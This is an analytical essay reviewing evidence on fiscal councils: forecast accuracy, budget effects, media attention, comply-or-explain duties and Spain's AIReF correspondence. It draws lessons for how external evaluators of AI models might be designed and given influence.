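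Metz and colleagues found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth and of government revenue and expenditure. Growth forecasts improved within two years, while revenue and expenditure forecasts took four to five. The results held under other methods of identifying the effect and other measures of accuracy. This is the strongest evidence so far that councils cause better forecasts, but it assumes that forecasts in adopting countries would otherwise have followed the same trend as elsewhere, which nobody can check directly for the years after adoption.

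The finding on growth conflicts less with the 2018 study than it appears to. The earlier estimate was too imprecise to rule out an improvement of half a point. The slow gains in budget forecasts also suggest that the 2018 study was done too early, since about half of the councils founded after 2007 had started work only after 2013.

Metz and colleagues interpret the delay as an effect of reputation, with governments changing their forecasting habits after years of scrutiny. This would fit the signalling model, in which a council has influence by changing what governments expect to gain from misleading people. But ministries may instead have learned better methods from their councils, which would also take time. Either explanation would be a reason not to judge an AI evaluator on its first year. UK AISI turned three in November 2026, so its effects might still be growing if they follow the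 pattern of fiscal councils. However, developers release models more often than governments present budgets, so they could learn faster.

### Deficits and debt

Better forecasts are a means to sounder budgets, but the causal evidence on whether fiscal councils improve budgets is less encouraging. Marcano, Sánchez and Puente (2024), in *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?*, compared each country that has a council with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mixture of countries without councils. They chose the weights so that the twin's debt or deficit closely followed the real country's before the council began. If the two diverge afterwards, the council may be the reason.

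The comparison covered 15 countries and their twins for budget balances, and 13 for debt, from seven years before the council to five years after. In the simplest version, councils improved the primary balance by 1.9 per cent of GDP, with a standard error of 0.9. Versions that also adjusted for income, inflation and the state of democracy gave 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, but neither was significant at the 5 per cent level. A related method that is better at detecting effects on volatile figures gave significant improvements of 1.8 to 2.6 per cent. No version showed a significant effect on debt or on the overall balance, which includes interest.

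Marcano and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that councils work, and they acknowledged that their sample might be too small to detect an effect. In the simplest version of their estimate, councils reduced debt by 4 per cent of GDP, but the standard error was nearly 8, so the true effect could be a much larger reduction or an increase. Five years is also a short time for smaller deficits to add up to visibly lower debt.

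Earlier results were mixed too. Marcano and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Maltritz and Wüste, who examined 27 EU countries between 1991 and 2011. They found no significant link between councils and budget balances in general, but a positive one in countries that also had fiscal rules. This seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that strict rules weaken a council's effect on growth forecasts, but the findings may both be true if rules improve final budgets while also giving ministries a reason to bias their forecasts.

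### Which design features matter?

For anyone designing an evaluator, the most important result in the 2018 study is in a footnote. Beetsma and colleagues replaced the variable for having any council with variables for councils with a particular feature, such as legal independence or budget safeguards, but could not identify features that were more influential than others. They also compared old councils with new ones, and councils that countries had created on their own initiative with those created under outside pressure, but the sample was again too small for robust results.

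The data behind the footnote could not distinguish one council design from another, so the footnote is not evidence that design is unimportant. The data cover 27 countries, with only about 100 observations of a country with a council. Fixed effects make the comparison harder because they rely on changes within a country, and a council's legal status or funding arrangements rarely change.

The IMF's 2013 study appears to be more specific. Its staff examined the primary balance in 58 advanced and emerging economies between 1990 and 2011, testing one feature at a time. The intervals below are calculated from the published estimates and t-statistics.

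| Feature | Estimated effect on the primary balance, % of GDP | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any council | 0.54 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| Legal independence | 0.93 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| Protected budget | 0.39 | −0.7 to 1.5 |
| Monitors fiscal rules | 1.52 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Costs new measures | 1.36 | 0.3 to 2.4 |
| Assesses forecasts | 1.29 | 0.4 to 2.2 |
| High media impact | 0.90 | 0.1 to 1.7 |

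The intervals all overlap, so the data do not establish that monitoring fiscal rules matters most or that a protected budget hardly matters. The effect of protecting a council's budget is uncertain, and its interval includes the central estimate for legal independence.

A second problem is that good features tend to occur together. The correlation was 0.89 between legal independence and high media impact, 0.81 between media impact and a role in assessing forecasts, and 0.77 between media impact and a protected budget, where 1 means that two features always coincide. The IMF staff's estimate of the effect of media impact therefore partly measured the effect of legal independence, and vice versa. The staff warned of this and, because reverse causality was also possible, described their results as correlations.

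The size of the estimated effects is another reason for caution. In the IMF's equation, most of one year's primary balance carries over to the next, so a council's effect builds up over time. The equation implies that a council that monitors fiscal rules would eventually improve the balance by nearly 9 per cent of GDP if debt and everything else stayed the same. An advisory body is unlikely to achieve that, so the estimate probably includes the effect of other reforms.

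The IMF's separate analysis of forecast errors in 26 countries between 1998 and 2010 did link councils with protected budgets to budget forecasts that were less optimistic by 0.82 per cent of GDP. But the figure was 0.78 for any council, 0.91 for legally independent councils and 0.86 for those with a forecasting role, which suggests that the variables largely identified the same countries. The results for "any council" and "high media impact" were identical to three decimal places, as they would be if every council in the sample counted as having high media impact. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of having a council at all. It also didn't include country fixed effects, so it compared different countries rather than each country with its own past.

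The 2022 study by Beetsma and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. They compared actual budget balances in 27 EU countries with forecasts. Having a fiscal council was associated with an improvement of 0.59 per cent of GDP in the balance relative to forecast. For councils that produced or assessed the economic forecast, the improvement was 0.22 and not significant. For those that also had high media impact, it was 0.53 and significant. The influence of a council's forecasting role may therefore depend on public attention.

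They urged care in reading these results because they too had to drop the country effects. A country with a lively press and an attentive public may have both a much-quoted council and a more cautious finance ministry. The outcome is also ambiguous. Beating a forecast is an improvement in Greece, whose forecasts were too optimistic by about 2 per cent of GDP on average. Luxembourg's were too pessimistic by 1.75 per cent, so more pessimism would make them less accurate. The average error across the EU was close to zero.

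Beetsma and colleagues also recommended that councils write the growth forecast themselves instead of endorsing the government's. They argued that a council will seldom take the drastic step of rejecting a forecast, so a ministry can skew its forecast somewhat and still have it endorsed. The argument is reasonable, but they cannot test it with their statistics, which group councils that write forecasts with councils that check them.

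Marcano and colleagues also looked for differences by dividing councils into quarters according to their powers, independence and skill. Stronger councils usually had slightly better estimates, but none was significant. Each quarter contained about four of the 15 councils in the main comparison.

The IMF's 2025 indices provide better measurements but do not solve the causal problem. Alonso and colleagues scored fiscal rules on their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility, and fiscal councils on their mandates, independence and communication. Advanced economies, especially in Europe, had the highest council scores. Countries with strong councils also tended to have strong rules, and those with strong rules tended to have better fiscal discipline. These correlations don't establish whether a country would become more disciplined if it improved its council and left its rules alone.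 Each index also combines into a single score the features that a designer would want to choose between.

Of the four design features that could apply to AI evaluators, legal independence and media attention have some statistical support, but mostly in combination with other features. The results for budget independence depend on which outcome is measured. Neither the IMF's 2013 regressions nor those of Beetsma and colleagues separately estimate the effect of a duty to comply or explain, and the 2018 study describes experience with such duties as mixed.

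Statistics on AI evaluators would face the same problems with far fewer cases. A handful of organisations test leading models, and developers largely choose whether to take part. A law requiring all developers to accept testing would reduce self-selection, much as the EU's requirement did for fiscal councils, and a staggered start would make comparisons easier. These measures would not be enough to separate the effects of individual features. The most useful evidence for that would come from an evaluator that gained or lost one feature, such as a protected budget, while its staff, mandate and public profile stayed the same.

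## Press coverage and public attention

Publicity could change a budget if the press reports a fiscal council's finding, the public thinks worse of the government as a result, and the government then changes course. There is good evidence that the press reports on councils, especially when budgets go wrong. There is much less evidence that councils' findings change anyone's mind. Countries with more press coverage of councils or fiscal rules tend to have sounder budgets, but the coverage may not be the reason.

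The government may also react even if the public does not. A minister who fears a bad headline might drop a plan that voters would never have noticed. Studies that compare headlines with deficits therefore provide little evidence about public opinion.

### How researchers count attention

The crudest measures rely on judgement. The IMF gives a yes-or-no mark for high media impact, and the European Commission uses a scale of one to three, based on a survey. Neither can distinguish a council that newspapers quote weekly from one they quote daily.

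For its 2013 study, the IMF also counted newspaper references to councils. It included only articles that contained fiscal terms such as "deficit" or "public debt", since a council that forecasts growth may also turn up in articles about house prices. It then converted the counts into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each council's count is above or below the average.

*How visible are independent fiscal institutions in public debate?*, from the think tank Bruegel, used the Factiva news database to count mentions of fiscal councils in leading national media between January 2012 and February 2019. The median council across 18 countries had 162 mentions a year, or about three a week. The table shows four of the councils, with a column that adjusts for population.

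| Country | Mentions per year, 2012–2018 | Approximate mentions per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6,142 | 94 |
| Spain | 3,459 | 74 |
| Netherlands | 1,694 | 100 |
| Malta | 3 | 7 |

The British council had about 2,000 times as many mentions as the Maltese one, but only about 14 times as many per inhabitant. Some of the remaining gap may come from the Factiva database. Bruegel left out ten EU countries because Factiva covered too little of their national press, and Factiva's coverage of the others probably varies too.

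Press mentions are also a poor measure of influence. A fiscal council may be quiet because the budget is sound. One that constantly raises the alarm may get plenty of coverage until journalists and readers can no longer tell its serious warnings from its routine ones. For both reasons, Bruegel cautioned against using its figures to rank councils.

### What gets a council into the news

Councils get more coverage when there is more to criticise. Debrun and colleagues compared councils' press mentions with budget developments as they happened, and found that councils were more active and more prominent when budgets slipped or governments made large policy changes. They called this a necessary condition for their theory that councils work by informing voters. An early version of their work covered a small sample of mature European councils and two case studies. When the IMF looked at a wider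 group of councils, coverage had only a weak positive correlation with the size of the planned change in the budget balance.

Mentions of Italy's council tend to peak between September and November, when parliament debates the draft budget. The peak was especially high in 2018, when the government and the European Commission were arguing over whether the budget broke EU rules. Coverage of Spain's council peaks at other times, when it publishes reports on subjects such as regional budgets or social security. Bruegel could not say which approach works better. The Spanish peaks are more useful to a researcher because the council's own reports seem to cause them, whereas Italy's budget would have been in the news anyway.

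In *Does Media Visibility Make EU Fiscal Rules More Effective?*, Mohl, Mourre and colleagues (2021) searched a European Commission database of almost 300 million articles from 28 countries, published between 2004 and 2020, for reporting on fiscal rules and councils. They found that articles about fiscal rules were more common in bad economic times and when the Commission released important fiscal news. Such articles also seem to have become more common after countries created fiscal councils. Some articles that mention fiscal rules stress the need to control debt, while others stress growth or the inequality that austerity can cause.

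A council's design may also affect its coverage. The IMF found that independent councils had a higher average media score than others, as did councils in countries with tighter fiscal rules. The sample was small, and a few outliers influenced the result for rules. Still, it is plausible that rules help, because "the budget breaks the limit" is an easier story to write than "the medium-term path looks imprudent". An AI evaluator might likewise get more coverage by testing models against a threshold that the developer has already published.

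### Do people listen?

Councils themselves doubt that the public pays much attention. Bach (2020), in *Fiscal councils’ impact on promoting transparency and accountability in public finance management*, sent a questionnaire to 25 councils in 2016 and received answers from 18 EU countries. It asked about all three steps:

- **Reporting.** Nine of 17 councils said that all major media reported breaches of fiscal rules and that public debate followed. Fewer than half said the same about compliance with the rules.
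- **Public reaction.** Six of 13 said that citizens mostly knew about poor transparency and accountability in budgeting but did not react publicly. Very few said that the public pressed politicians to do better.
- **Government reaction.** Nine said that the government felt obliged to explain a breach, and seven said that it usually did not respond in public.

The councils also rated their own effect on public information, transparency and politicians' accountability. Nine chose "good", the middle of five options, while five chose "sufficient", two "very good", one "insufficient" and none "excellent". These ratings are weak evidence of influence because councils have an interest in believing that their work matters. Their answers about public reaction are more credible because they are unflattering.

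In *The impact of fiscal councils on public perception*, Morda, Zeman and Klement (2024) tested whether naming a fiscal council as its source makes a warning more persuasive. They ran a survey experiment online in the Czech Republic in December 2022 with 900 people, using quotas for gender, age, education and size of town. Everyone read the same warning that the state budget would soon become impossible to finance and that after 2040 the country would face a Greek-style debt crisis, with drastic cuts to pensions and health care. The text named the Czech fiscal council as the source for 311 people, cited "some economists" for 292, and gave no source for 297.

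The table compares people who saw the council's name with those who saw no source. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people who saw the name were less likely to give that answer. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Answer | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the warning | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.14 |
| Finds the warning credible | 0.98 | 0.70 to 1.38 |
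| Would pay more tax | 0.83 | 0.60 to 1.16 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and neither is the effect of "some economists". But the intervals make a large benefit from the council's name unlikely, at least for taxes. About 60 per cent of all respondents said they would pay more, and from that starting point the name might have raised the share by up to 4 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13.

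Politics mattered more. Relative to the comparison group, left-wing respondents had about a third of the odds of agreeing, and right-wing respondents had 1.8 times the odds. Jürgens (2026), in *Passing the Partisan Filter*, likewise found that Germans' opinions on public deficits correlated strongly with party preference, and that different narratives about debt had no pronounced, uniform effect on those opinions.

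The Czech respondents may also have been too worried already for a name to matter. They ranked public debt second only to inflation among the country's problems. More than 89 per cent thought the debt problem was worse in 2021 than in 2013, although debt had fallen from 44.4 to 42 per cent of GDP. Morda and colleagues suggested the council's own work might help explain this pessimism, but their experiment can't show whether it did.

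The experiment also didn't test the effect of the warning itself, because every group read it. Facts about debt may well have an effect. In an Italian experiment, giving randomly chosen people objective information about government debt made them more sensitive to its risks (Bordignon, Gatti and Turati, 2025, *Are citizens willing to reduce public debt?*). But people may respond differently to a council's verdict on a budget, and they can worry about debt without blaming the government for it.

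The middle step therefore remains largely untested. Researchers could test it directly by showing some people a council's approval of a budget, others its objection and a third group neither, then asking everyone how they rate the government and how they would vote. Repeating the questions a few months later would also help, since an election may be years away.

Morda and colleagues concluded that councils should focus on getting fiscal issues into the media rather than on persuading people. They drew on agenda-setting theory, which holds that the media direct public attention towards particular topics. The advice may be sound, but their experiment doesn't directly support it because it varied the source of a message, not the amount of coverage.

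### Does coverage change budgets?

The 2013 IMF regressions linked high media impact to better primary balances, but could not separate its effect from that of legal independence. Mohl and colleagues used a finer measure of attention and found that countries complied better with EU fiscal rules when the media reported more on those rules. National media seemed to have more effect than regional media. But they measured coverage of the rules in general, so their result does not isolate the effect of a council's verdict.

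Large deficits also seem to cause coverage, since reporting increases when budgets slip and in bad economic times. But if that were the only link, more coverage would go with worse budgets and poorer compliance, and both studies found the opposite. Because bad news attracts reporters, the studies may even understate the benefit of coverage.

As with the earlier cross-country results, an attentive public may cause both the coverage and the careful budgets. An improvement that follows coverage might also have happened without it. Suppose a country's deficit is usually 3 per cent of GDP but reaches 5 per cent in an unlucky year, when newspapers report heavily on the council. A year later the deficit is back to 3 per cent. The coverage seems to have cut the deficit by 2 percentage points, although it would have fallen anyway.

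Debrun and colleagues found only a weak correlation between coverage and later policy changes. This is more discouraging than it looks, because ordinary recovery from bad years should have strengthened the correlation. But councils may get the most coverage when they face the most stubborn governments, which would weaken it. The result is evidence against a large, visible effect of headlines, but it doesn't rule out that governments change their plans beforehand to avoid them.

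The most detailed recent study, *The role of communication for EU independent fiscal institutions* (Brinkman, Camilleri and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 28 institutions in 26 EU countries in February 2025 about how they organise their communication, publish and promote their research, and track their influence. Institutions that communicated more intensively needed more staff and money, and had better media visibility. Attention therefore depends partly on budget, which is another reason the two are hard to separate statistically.

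Brinkman and colleagues then used cluster analysis to group institutions by their communication habits and compare those habits with results such as deviation from the EU deficit rule and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. Some features of communication were associated with better fiscal outcomes both before and after 2020, when the EU suspended its usual limits because of the pandemic. But groups with different habits sometimes had the same average deviation from the deficit rule, and styles changed between the two periods. The study found no single approach to communication that works for every institution.

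The study acknowledges that the associations it found are not necessarily causal. It covered only 28 institutions, so each group must be small. The institutions described their own practices and their network published the study, so it has some of the same weakness as the 2016 questionnaire. It is better evidence of what councils do to get attention than of what that attention achieves.

### Counting coverage of AI evaluations

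Researchers could count coverage of AI evaluators much as Bruegel did for fiscal councils, but they would have to separate reports of findings from mere mentions. The press mentioned UK AISI, for example, because Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which had no findings about that model to report. Press reports may also omit the evaluator's name when the developer publishes the findings in its own system card. Journalists have little to cover when an evaluator stops publishing its research, as CAISI reportedly did.

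New models attract press coverage whether or not anyone has tested them, so coverage of evaluators will probably rise around releases, as coverage of Italy's fiscal council does around budgets. The effect of evaluators' reports on coverage would be easier to measure if evaluators chose their own publication dates, as Spain's fiscal council does. Researchers could compare coverage just before and just after such a report, then check whether developers changed a safeguard or release plan they had already announced.

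Who reads the coverage may matter more than how much of it there is. If regulators and large public buyers are an AI evaluator's most promising audience, a report that they read closely could have more influence than a week of national headlines. A count of newspaper mentions would not capture that influence.

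## Duties on governments to comply or explain

EU law now requires member states to impose a duty on their governments to comply with fiscal councils or explain why they do not. Spain has had such a duty since 2013, and published correspondence shows that its finance ministry regularly answers the council but can still avoid saying whether it will do what the council asked.

### From company boards to budgets

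The "comply or explain" principle began in corporate governance in the United Kingdom in the early 1990s and then spread to Western Europe, according to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. A code sets out good practice, and a company that departs from it has to explain why. For example, if the code recommends that different people serve as chair and chief executive, a family firm can give both jobs to its founder as long as it tells shareholders the reason. A binding law would have to forbid or allow the arrangement for every company.

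A company could also write that "the board considers the present arrangement appropriate". That sentence would fit any company and any departure from the code, so firms can use it whether or not they have a good reason. A reason that refers to facts, such as a handover planned for next spring, is riskier to invent because shareholders can check it.

Companies also write for readers who have power over them. Shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares, and Austaxpolicy argues that comply or explain has worked to a degree for companies because regulators can punish them. A fiscal council has no such power over a government. Austaxpolicy doubts that voters would punish the government instead, since many may be happy with an explanation that justifies more generous spending.

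European governments first applied the comply-or-explain principle to budgets in a narrow form. The Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty, used it in three situations: when a breach of the balanced-budget rule triggered a correction, while the country carried out that correction, and when a government invoked an escape clause. The treaty did not require governments to explain disagreements with their fiscal councils' growth forecasts.

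### What the EU directive requires

Directive 2024/1265, which amended the EU's 2011 rules on national budgetary frameworks, extends the duty to councils' ordinary work. The duty is in Article 8a(6), as the European Commission's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) notes, and it works as follows:

1. A fiscal council issues an assessment or opinion as part of its legal tasks. These include producing, assessing or endorsing economic forecasts, monitoring national fiscal rules, and judging whether the national budgetary framework is consistent and effective.
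2. The authorities responsible for the budget decide whether to follow it.
3. If they disagree, they have two months to explain their position. Ján Tóth, who chairs Slovakia's fiscal council, described this deadline to the news agency TASR in March 2025.
4. If no answer comes, the council has little recourse. Neither Tóth nor the Commission's later review of fiscal councils mentions a penalty for silence. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to put a directive into national law, but that is a slow and heavy remedy for a missing letter.

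A duty to comply or explain is hard to apply when the text that triggers it is imprecise. It is less obvious how a government would comply with an assessment than with a recommendation. If a council calls a growth forecast "somewhat optimistic", the ministry might lower the forecast by 0.1 percentage points and claim to have followed the advice, or leave it unchanged and claim that "somewhat" is within the margin of error.

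Few countries had such a broad duty before the directive. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), which covers the 31 councils operating that year, found that most member states had in practice applied the comply-or-explain principle only to the correction mechanism. Legal duties to respond to other assessments were less common, though the Commission did not count the countries that had them. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (2025), which used information from May 2024, found that virtually all member states would have to act on at least some of the directive's provisions on councils.

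Governments had until 31 December 2025 to change their laws, and several were slow. In spring 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on their progress, Belgium had named the laws it would probably amend but not the changes or a timetable, and Bulgaria had given no details. Czechia planned to adopt part of Article 8a(6) in 2026, after an election, and Denmark was still examining whether it needed to do anything. By February 2026 the Commission had started checking the national laws. The wider duty is therefore too new to judge by its results, and the best evidence comes from countries with older arrangements.

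### Replies without a law

Some governments answer their councils although no law requires it. In Denmark and the Netherlands, whose councils are among the oldest, this is an established tradition. Austria's government replies to the Fiscal Advisory Council because it has committed to doing so, and the finance ministry publishes the replies on its website. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on individual councils describes these replies as regular and meaningful. But the Austrian council also told the Commission that the official reaction in 2024 drew no meaningful media attention and took more than two months, which would have missed the directive's deadline.

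Belgium's government has no duty to reply to the Federal Planning Bureau. It must use the bureau's economic forecasts, a stricter rule than comply or explain because it leaves no choice. For budget forecasts, the government may use its own figures and need not justify any difference from the bureau's. In practice its figures stay close to the bureau's, which are public and serve as a reference point. This may be because the government wants to avoid an awkward comparison, or because both sets of budget forecasts start from the same economic forecast. If the government is avoiding the comparison, then a respected source can restrain a government by publishing its figures, even when the government has no duty to explain itself.

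These cases suggest that a council's standing may matter more than the legal form of the duty. The Commission similarly warned that a legal obligation does not guarantee a meaningful reaction or wide media coverage. However, a council founded in 2015 cannot rely on a tradition from the 1960s, and a new government can drop a tradition more easily than it can repeal a law.

### Spain's record

Spain's council, the Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility (AIReF), has had a legal right to explanations from the start. Its founding law, *Ley Orgánica 6/2013* (BOE, 2013), requires a public body that departs from the recommendations in an AIReF report to give its reasons and put the report in the file on the matter. The duty covers only the reports that the law provides for. AIReF can also publish opinions on its own initiative, but the bodies concerned may disregard those without giving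 reasons.

A list of this kind can go out of date. In 2025 AIReF made recommendations after reviewing the government's annual progress report on its new medium-term fiscal plan. The finance ministry (Ministerio de Hacienda) answered, but its *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al Informe de Seguimiento del Plan Fiscal* (2025) opens by pointing out that AIReF's law does not cover the progress report. The EU had created the new plans more than ten years after Spain passed that law. A less cooperative ministry could use this gap to avoid answering.

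AIReF publishes new recommendations every quarter. It also has an online tool that shows the reasons for each one and the reply, along with each public body's average response time and the share of recommendations it has promised to follow. The news site Crónica Económica described the results for the third quarter of 2024. AIReF had issued nine new recommendations, but because it sent some of them to several bodies, they counted as 43:

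| Recipient | Recommendations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 34 (27 of them as supervisor of regions and local authorities) | Promised to follow the one on the spending rule in part; rejected the rest |
| Economy ministry | 1 | Rejected it |
| National statistics institute | 2 | Agreed to bring forward some publications, but not all |
| Local authorities | 6 | Two promised to monitor their spending; four declined |

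None of the national bodies accepted a recommendation in full, but none appears to have ignored one either. Among the local authorities, a third accepted and two thirds refused with an explanation. These results cover only one three-month period, which is a small sample, and the next looked better for AIReF. Crónica Económica reported that AIReF issued six recommendations in the last three months of 2024, four of them to the finance ministry, and that the government promised to plan its finances realistically and credibly over the medium term.

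The explanations varied in quality. Vitoria-Gasteiz, a city in the Basque Country, replied that it met the spending rule if it excluded spending financed from past surpluses, as a provincial regulation allowed. AIReF answered that national law does not permit this exclusion. The city kept its position, but others could check its claim and see where the two sides disagreed. The statistics institute was also specific when asked to publish regional accounts earlier. It replied that, even with more money, it could publish them in October at best, which it considered too late to be useful.

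The finance ministry was vaguer when AIReF asked it to resume publishing the spending figures that let outsiders check whether each level of government was following the national rule. It replied that it already published everything the law required. That was presumably true, but AIReF had asked for more than the law required, and the ministry gave no reason why publishing the figures would be difficult or harmful.

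Even a high acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because a government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. In late 2024 the government promised realistic and credible medium-term planning, but in July 2026 AIReF was again asking it for a realistic and credible medium-term strategy. AIReF also listed Mallorca's island council, one of the two local authorities that agreed to watch their spending in 2024, among those at risk of breaking the spending rule in 2026. AIReF's early verdicts can be wrong too. It counted one recommendation from the third quarter of 2024 as partly fulfilled because it expected central government to keep to the spending rule that year, but by July 2025 it had concluded that central government had broken the national rule in 2024.

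A council could also raise its acceptance rate by recommending only what ministries already intend to do. A low rate may mean either that the government is stubborn or that the council recommends important changes.

### One recommendation from issue to reply

Spain's national spending rule limits how fast public spending may grow. According to AIReF, Article 21 of the country's budget stability law requires an administration that breaks the rule to present a plan for returning to it. In July 2025, Pérez Martínez (2025), head of AIReF's legal division, wrote to the finance ministry recommending that it present such a plan for central government's breach in 2024. Central government broke the rule again in 2025.

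On 15 July 2026 Pérez Martínez (2026) repeated the recommendation for the new breach, along with three others, in a letter addressed by name to the head of the minister's office. The letter set out what a reply should contain. The ministry had one month from the publication of AIReF's report to state whether it intended to comply. If so, it should describe its measures and give an approximate timetable. If not, it should explain why in a report, add the report to the file and send it to AIReF. AIReF set up this follow-up procedure itself in a 2015 resolution, and the article of the law that creates the duty does not set the deadline.

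AIReF's chair, Inés Olóndriz, had warned that meeting the national spending rule in 2026 would take an adjustment of more than €10 billion, or 0.6 per cent of GDP (The Corner, *AIReF demands €10 billion+ adjustment from government to meet national spending rule*, 2026). A plan would have committed the government to saying where the money would come from.

The ministry answered all four recommendations in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al Informe sobre la ejecución presupuestaria, deuda pública* (2026).

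| AIReF's recommendation | The ministry's reply |
|---|---|
| Adopt a credible medium-term strategy, present the 2027 budget and send the EU its budget plan on time | Spain already has such a strategy and will send the plan on time; no date for presenting the budget |
| Present a plan to correct central government's breach of the spending rule in 2025 | Other indicators are good and some of the spending was exceptional; no answer on whether it will present a plan |
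| Activate preventive measures for Barcelona's city council, Valencia's provincial council and Mallorca's island council | The ministry does not supervise the first two and may lack enough data until the fourth quarter |
| Monitor the 2026 budgets of three municipalities | It will check their second-quarter figures and send any formal demands in the first half of September |

On the second recommendation, the ministry wrote that it had already answered the same point a year earlier. It argued that the breach should be seen in context, because the public deficit had fallen to 2.4 per cent of GDP, debt was lower than planned, and Spain was within the margins of the EU's own spending rule. It added that court rulings and defence commitments had pushed up central government's spending. These arguments have merit, and a reader might well conclude that a country which meets the EU's rule needn't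 worry much about a stricter national one.

But Pérez Martínez had asked whether the ministry would present the plan, and the ministry did not answer yes or no. It also did not discuss Article 21, the basis for the recommendation. If AIReF reads the law correctly, the ministry was explaining why it would not follow a recommendation to do what the law already required. Comply or explain suits such a case poorly because it makes a legal obligation look like something two institutions can reasonably disagree about.

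The ministry's most useful answer was to the request that took the least effort to meet, because anyone could check in late September whether it had examined the accounts of Murcia, Aranjuez and Navalcarnero. The full published reply is undated. It mentions a cabinet decision of 21 July and refers to September as still to come, but that isn't precise enough to show whether the ministry met its one-month deadline.

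A government can also reply without conceding anything by saying that it already complies. In an earlier exchange, in April 2025, AIReF recommended that the ministry monitor spending and set up the coordination needed to keep all levels of government within the national and European rules. The reply in the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al Informe sobre los Presupuestos Iniciales* (2025) begins with that claim. That July AIReF made almost the same recommendation in the letter that recorded central government's breach in 2024. The ministry may have meant only that it was monitoring spending, which can be true even while spending exceeds the limit AIReF was concerned about.

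Some of what AIReF asked for did happen. In July 2025 it urged the ministry to propose new deficit and debt targets, and in July 2026 the government sent parliament targets for 2027 to 2029. Parliament rejected them twice. It is hard to credit AIReF with the proposal, since the law requires such targets anyway. The rejections also show that a ministry may accept advice and still be unable to carry it out.

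### Public debate and anticipation

A duty to comply or explain can influence governments even though they seldom back down when they explain themselves. The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, argued in an annual report quoted by Austaxpolicy that the principle has its strongest influence "via the public debate it triggers". A minister who has to defend a decision in public is under pressure to act responsibly. Once everyone expects this, ministers should start to consider the council's likely objections when they draft proposals, before anyone invokes the duty.

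The first half of this argument depends on people paying attention to governments' replies, and there is little evidence that they do. Austria's government published its reply in 2024, but it attracted little attention. Fiscal councils have reported that citizens mostly do not react to poor budgeting. A reply of several pages about computable expenditure is unlikely to change that, although an opposition politician or a journalist might find a damaging sentence in it.

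The second half is harder to test, because AIReF's records leave out proposals that ministries dropped in anticipation. A low acceptance rate is therefore consistent with ministries having dropped many such proposals or none. AIReF's repeated requests for a corrective plan at least show that anticipation has limits, because the ministry knew from the year before that the recommendation was coming and had an answer ready.

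Beetsma and colleagues judged in 2018 that experience with comply or explain was mixed, and the Spanish correspondence and the Commission's review give little reason to revise that judgement. The duty appears to be good at getting governments to reply, but we don't know whether it changes their budgets.

### What makes a reply useful

Spain's exchanges suggest that the wording of a recommendation matters most in making the duty useful rather than a formality. When AIReF asked for a "realistic and credible" strategy, the ministry could reply that it had one, but the ministry gave a date when asked to monitor three named municipalities. A council that wants a clear answer should ask for an action that outsiders can check.

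The request for a corrective plan was as specific as it could be, but the ministry was still able to reply without stating its decision. If it had been required to begin with "accepted", "accepted in part" or "rejected", it would have had to state its decision, and it could still have made its case about the deficit and defence spending. Without a similar requirement, an AI developer could be just as evasive when answering a report of a jailbreak.

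A deadline and a named respondent keep a letter from being passed between departments until the budget is law. Spain has both, and its one-month limit is shorter than the EU's two-month limit. The limit should also suit the timing of the decision, since a reply eight weeks after a council's report is of little use if parliament votes on the budget after six. Dating the replies would let outsiders check whether governments met the deadline, and would take almost no effort.

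Publication allows the council to respond. AIReF's reply to Vitoria-Gasteiz was useful because a reader without legal training would not have known from the city's explanation alone that the exclusion was disputed. Spanish law already requires AIReF to post a public warning on its website if a public body withholds information that AIReF needs, and serious or repeated refusals can lead to sanctions. The article on recommendations does not require a similar warning when a reply is missing or evasive. Adding this requirement would leave the government just as free to reject the advice. Spain amended AIReF's statute by decree in December 2025, but only to require regular external evaluations of AIReF itself (BOE, 2025).

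Follow-up in parliament is the least developed of these features. Ministers can be vague more comfortably in a letter than in front of a committee that has the council's report. According to the European Commission, about a third of EU fiscal councils appeared before their parliaments at least four times in 2024, but a quarter received no invitation. That year, AIReF recommended that the finance ministry appear before Congress to explain the growth in central government's spending. The ministry replied that it was already monitoring the figures continuously.

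## Mandates, budgets and appointments when governments push back

Spain's council could ask for the same corrective plan two years in a row because it still had money, staff, data and a head with authority to publish. A government that dislikes a council's findings can try to take any of these away, or it can announce a policy before the council has seen it. Legal protection has helped councils most when it settled practical matters in advance, such as who funds them and who runs them when the head leaves, and much less against a government with the votes to change the law.

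### Hungary's lost analysts

Hungary's parliament set up a fiscal council in 2009, with an office of analysts to support it. In 2010 the council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government, whose alliance held two thirds of the seats in parliament. *Principles for independent fiscal institutions and case studies* (von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner, 2016) notes that the office's resources fell sharply at the end of 2010, and the analysts lost their jobs.

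The council had a statute, but the majority that passed the budget could also rewrite the statute. A new council replaced it, consisting of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. A new constitution then let the new council block budgets that break the country's debt rule, which the first council could not do.

Hungary's government increased its fiscal council's power to act on problems while removing its capacity to find them. Few fiscal councils are stronger on paper, but *Independent fiscal institutions*, an OECD working paper (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024), lists Hungary's with three full-time staff. An office that small can hardly test the forecasts behind a national budget. The council's three members also owe their posts, directly or indirectly, to the parliamentary majority.

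### Eleven months without the promised money

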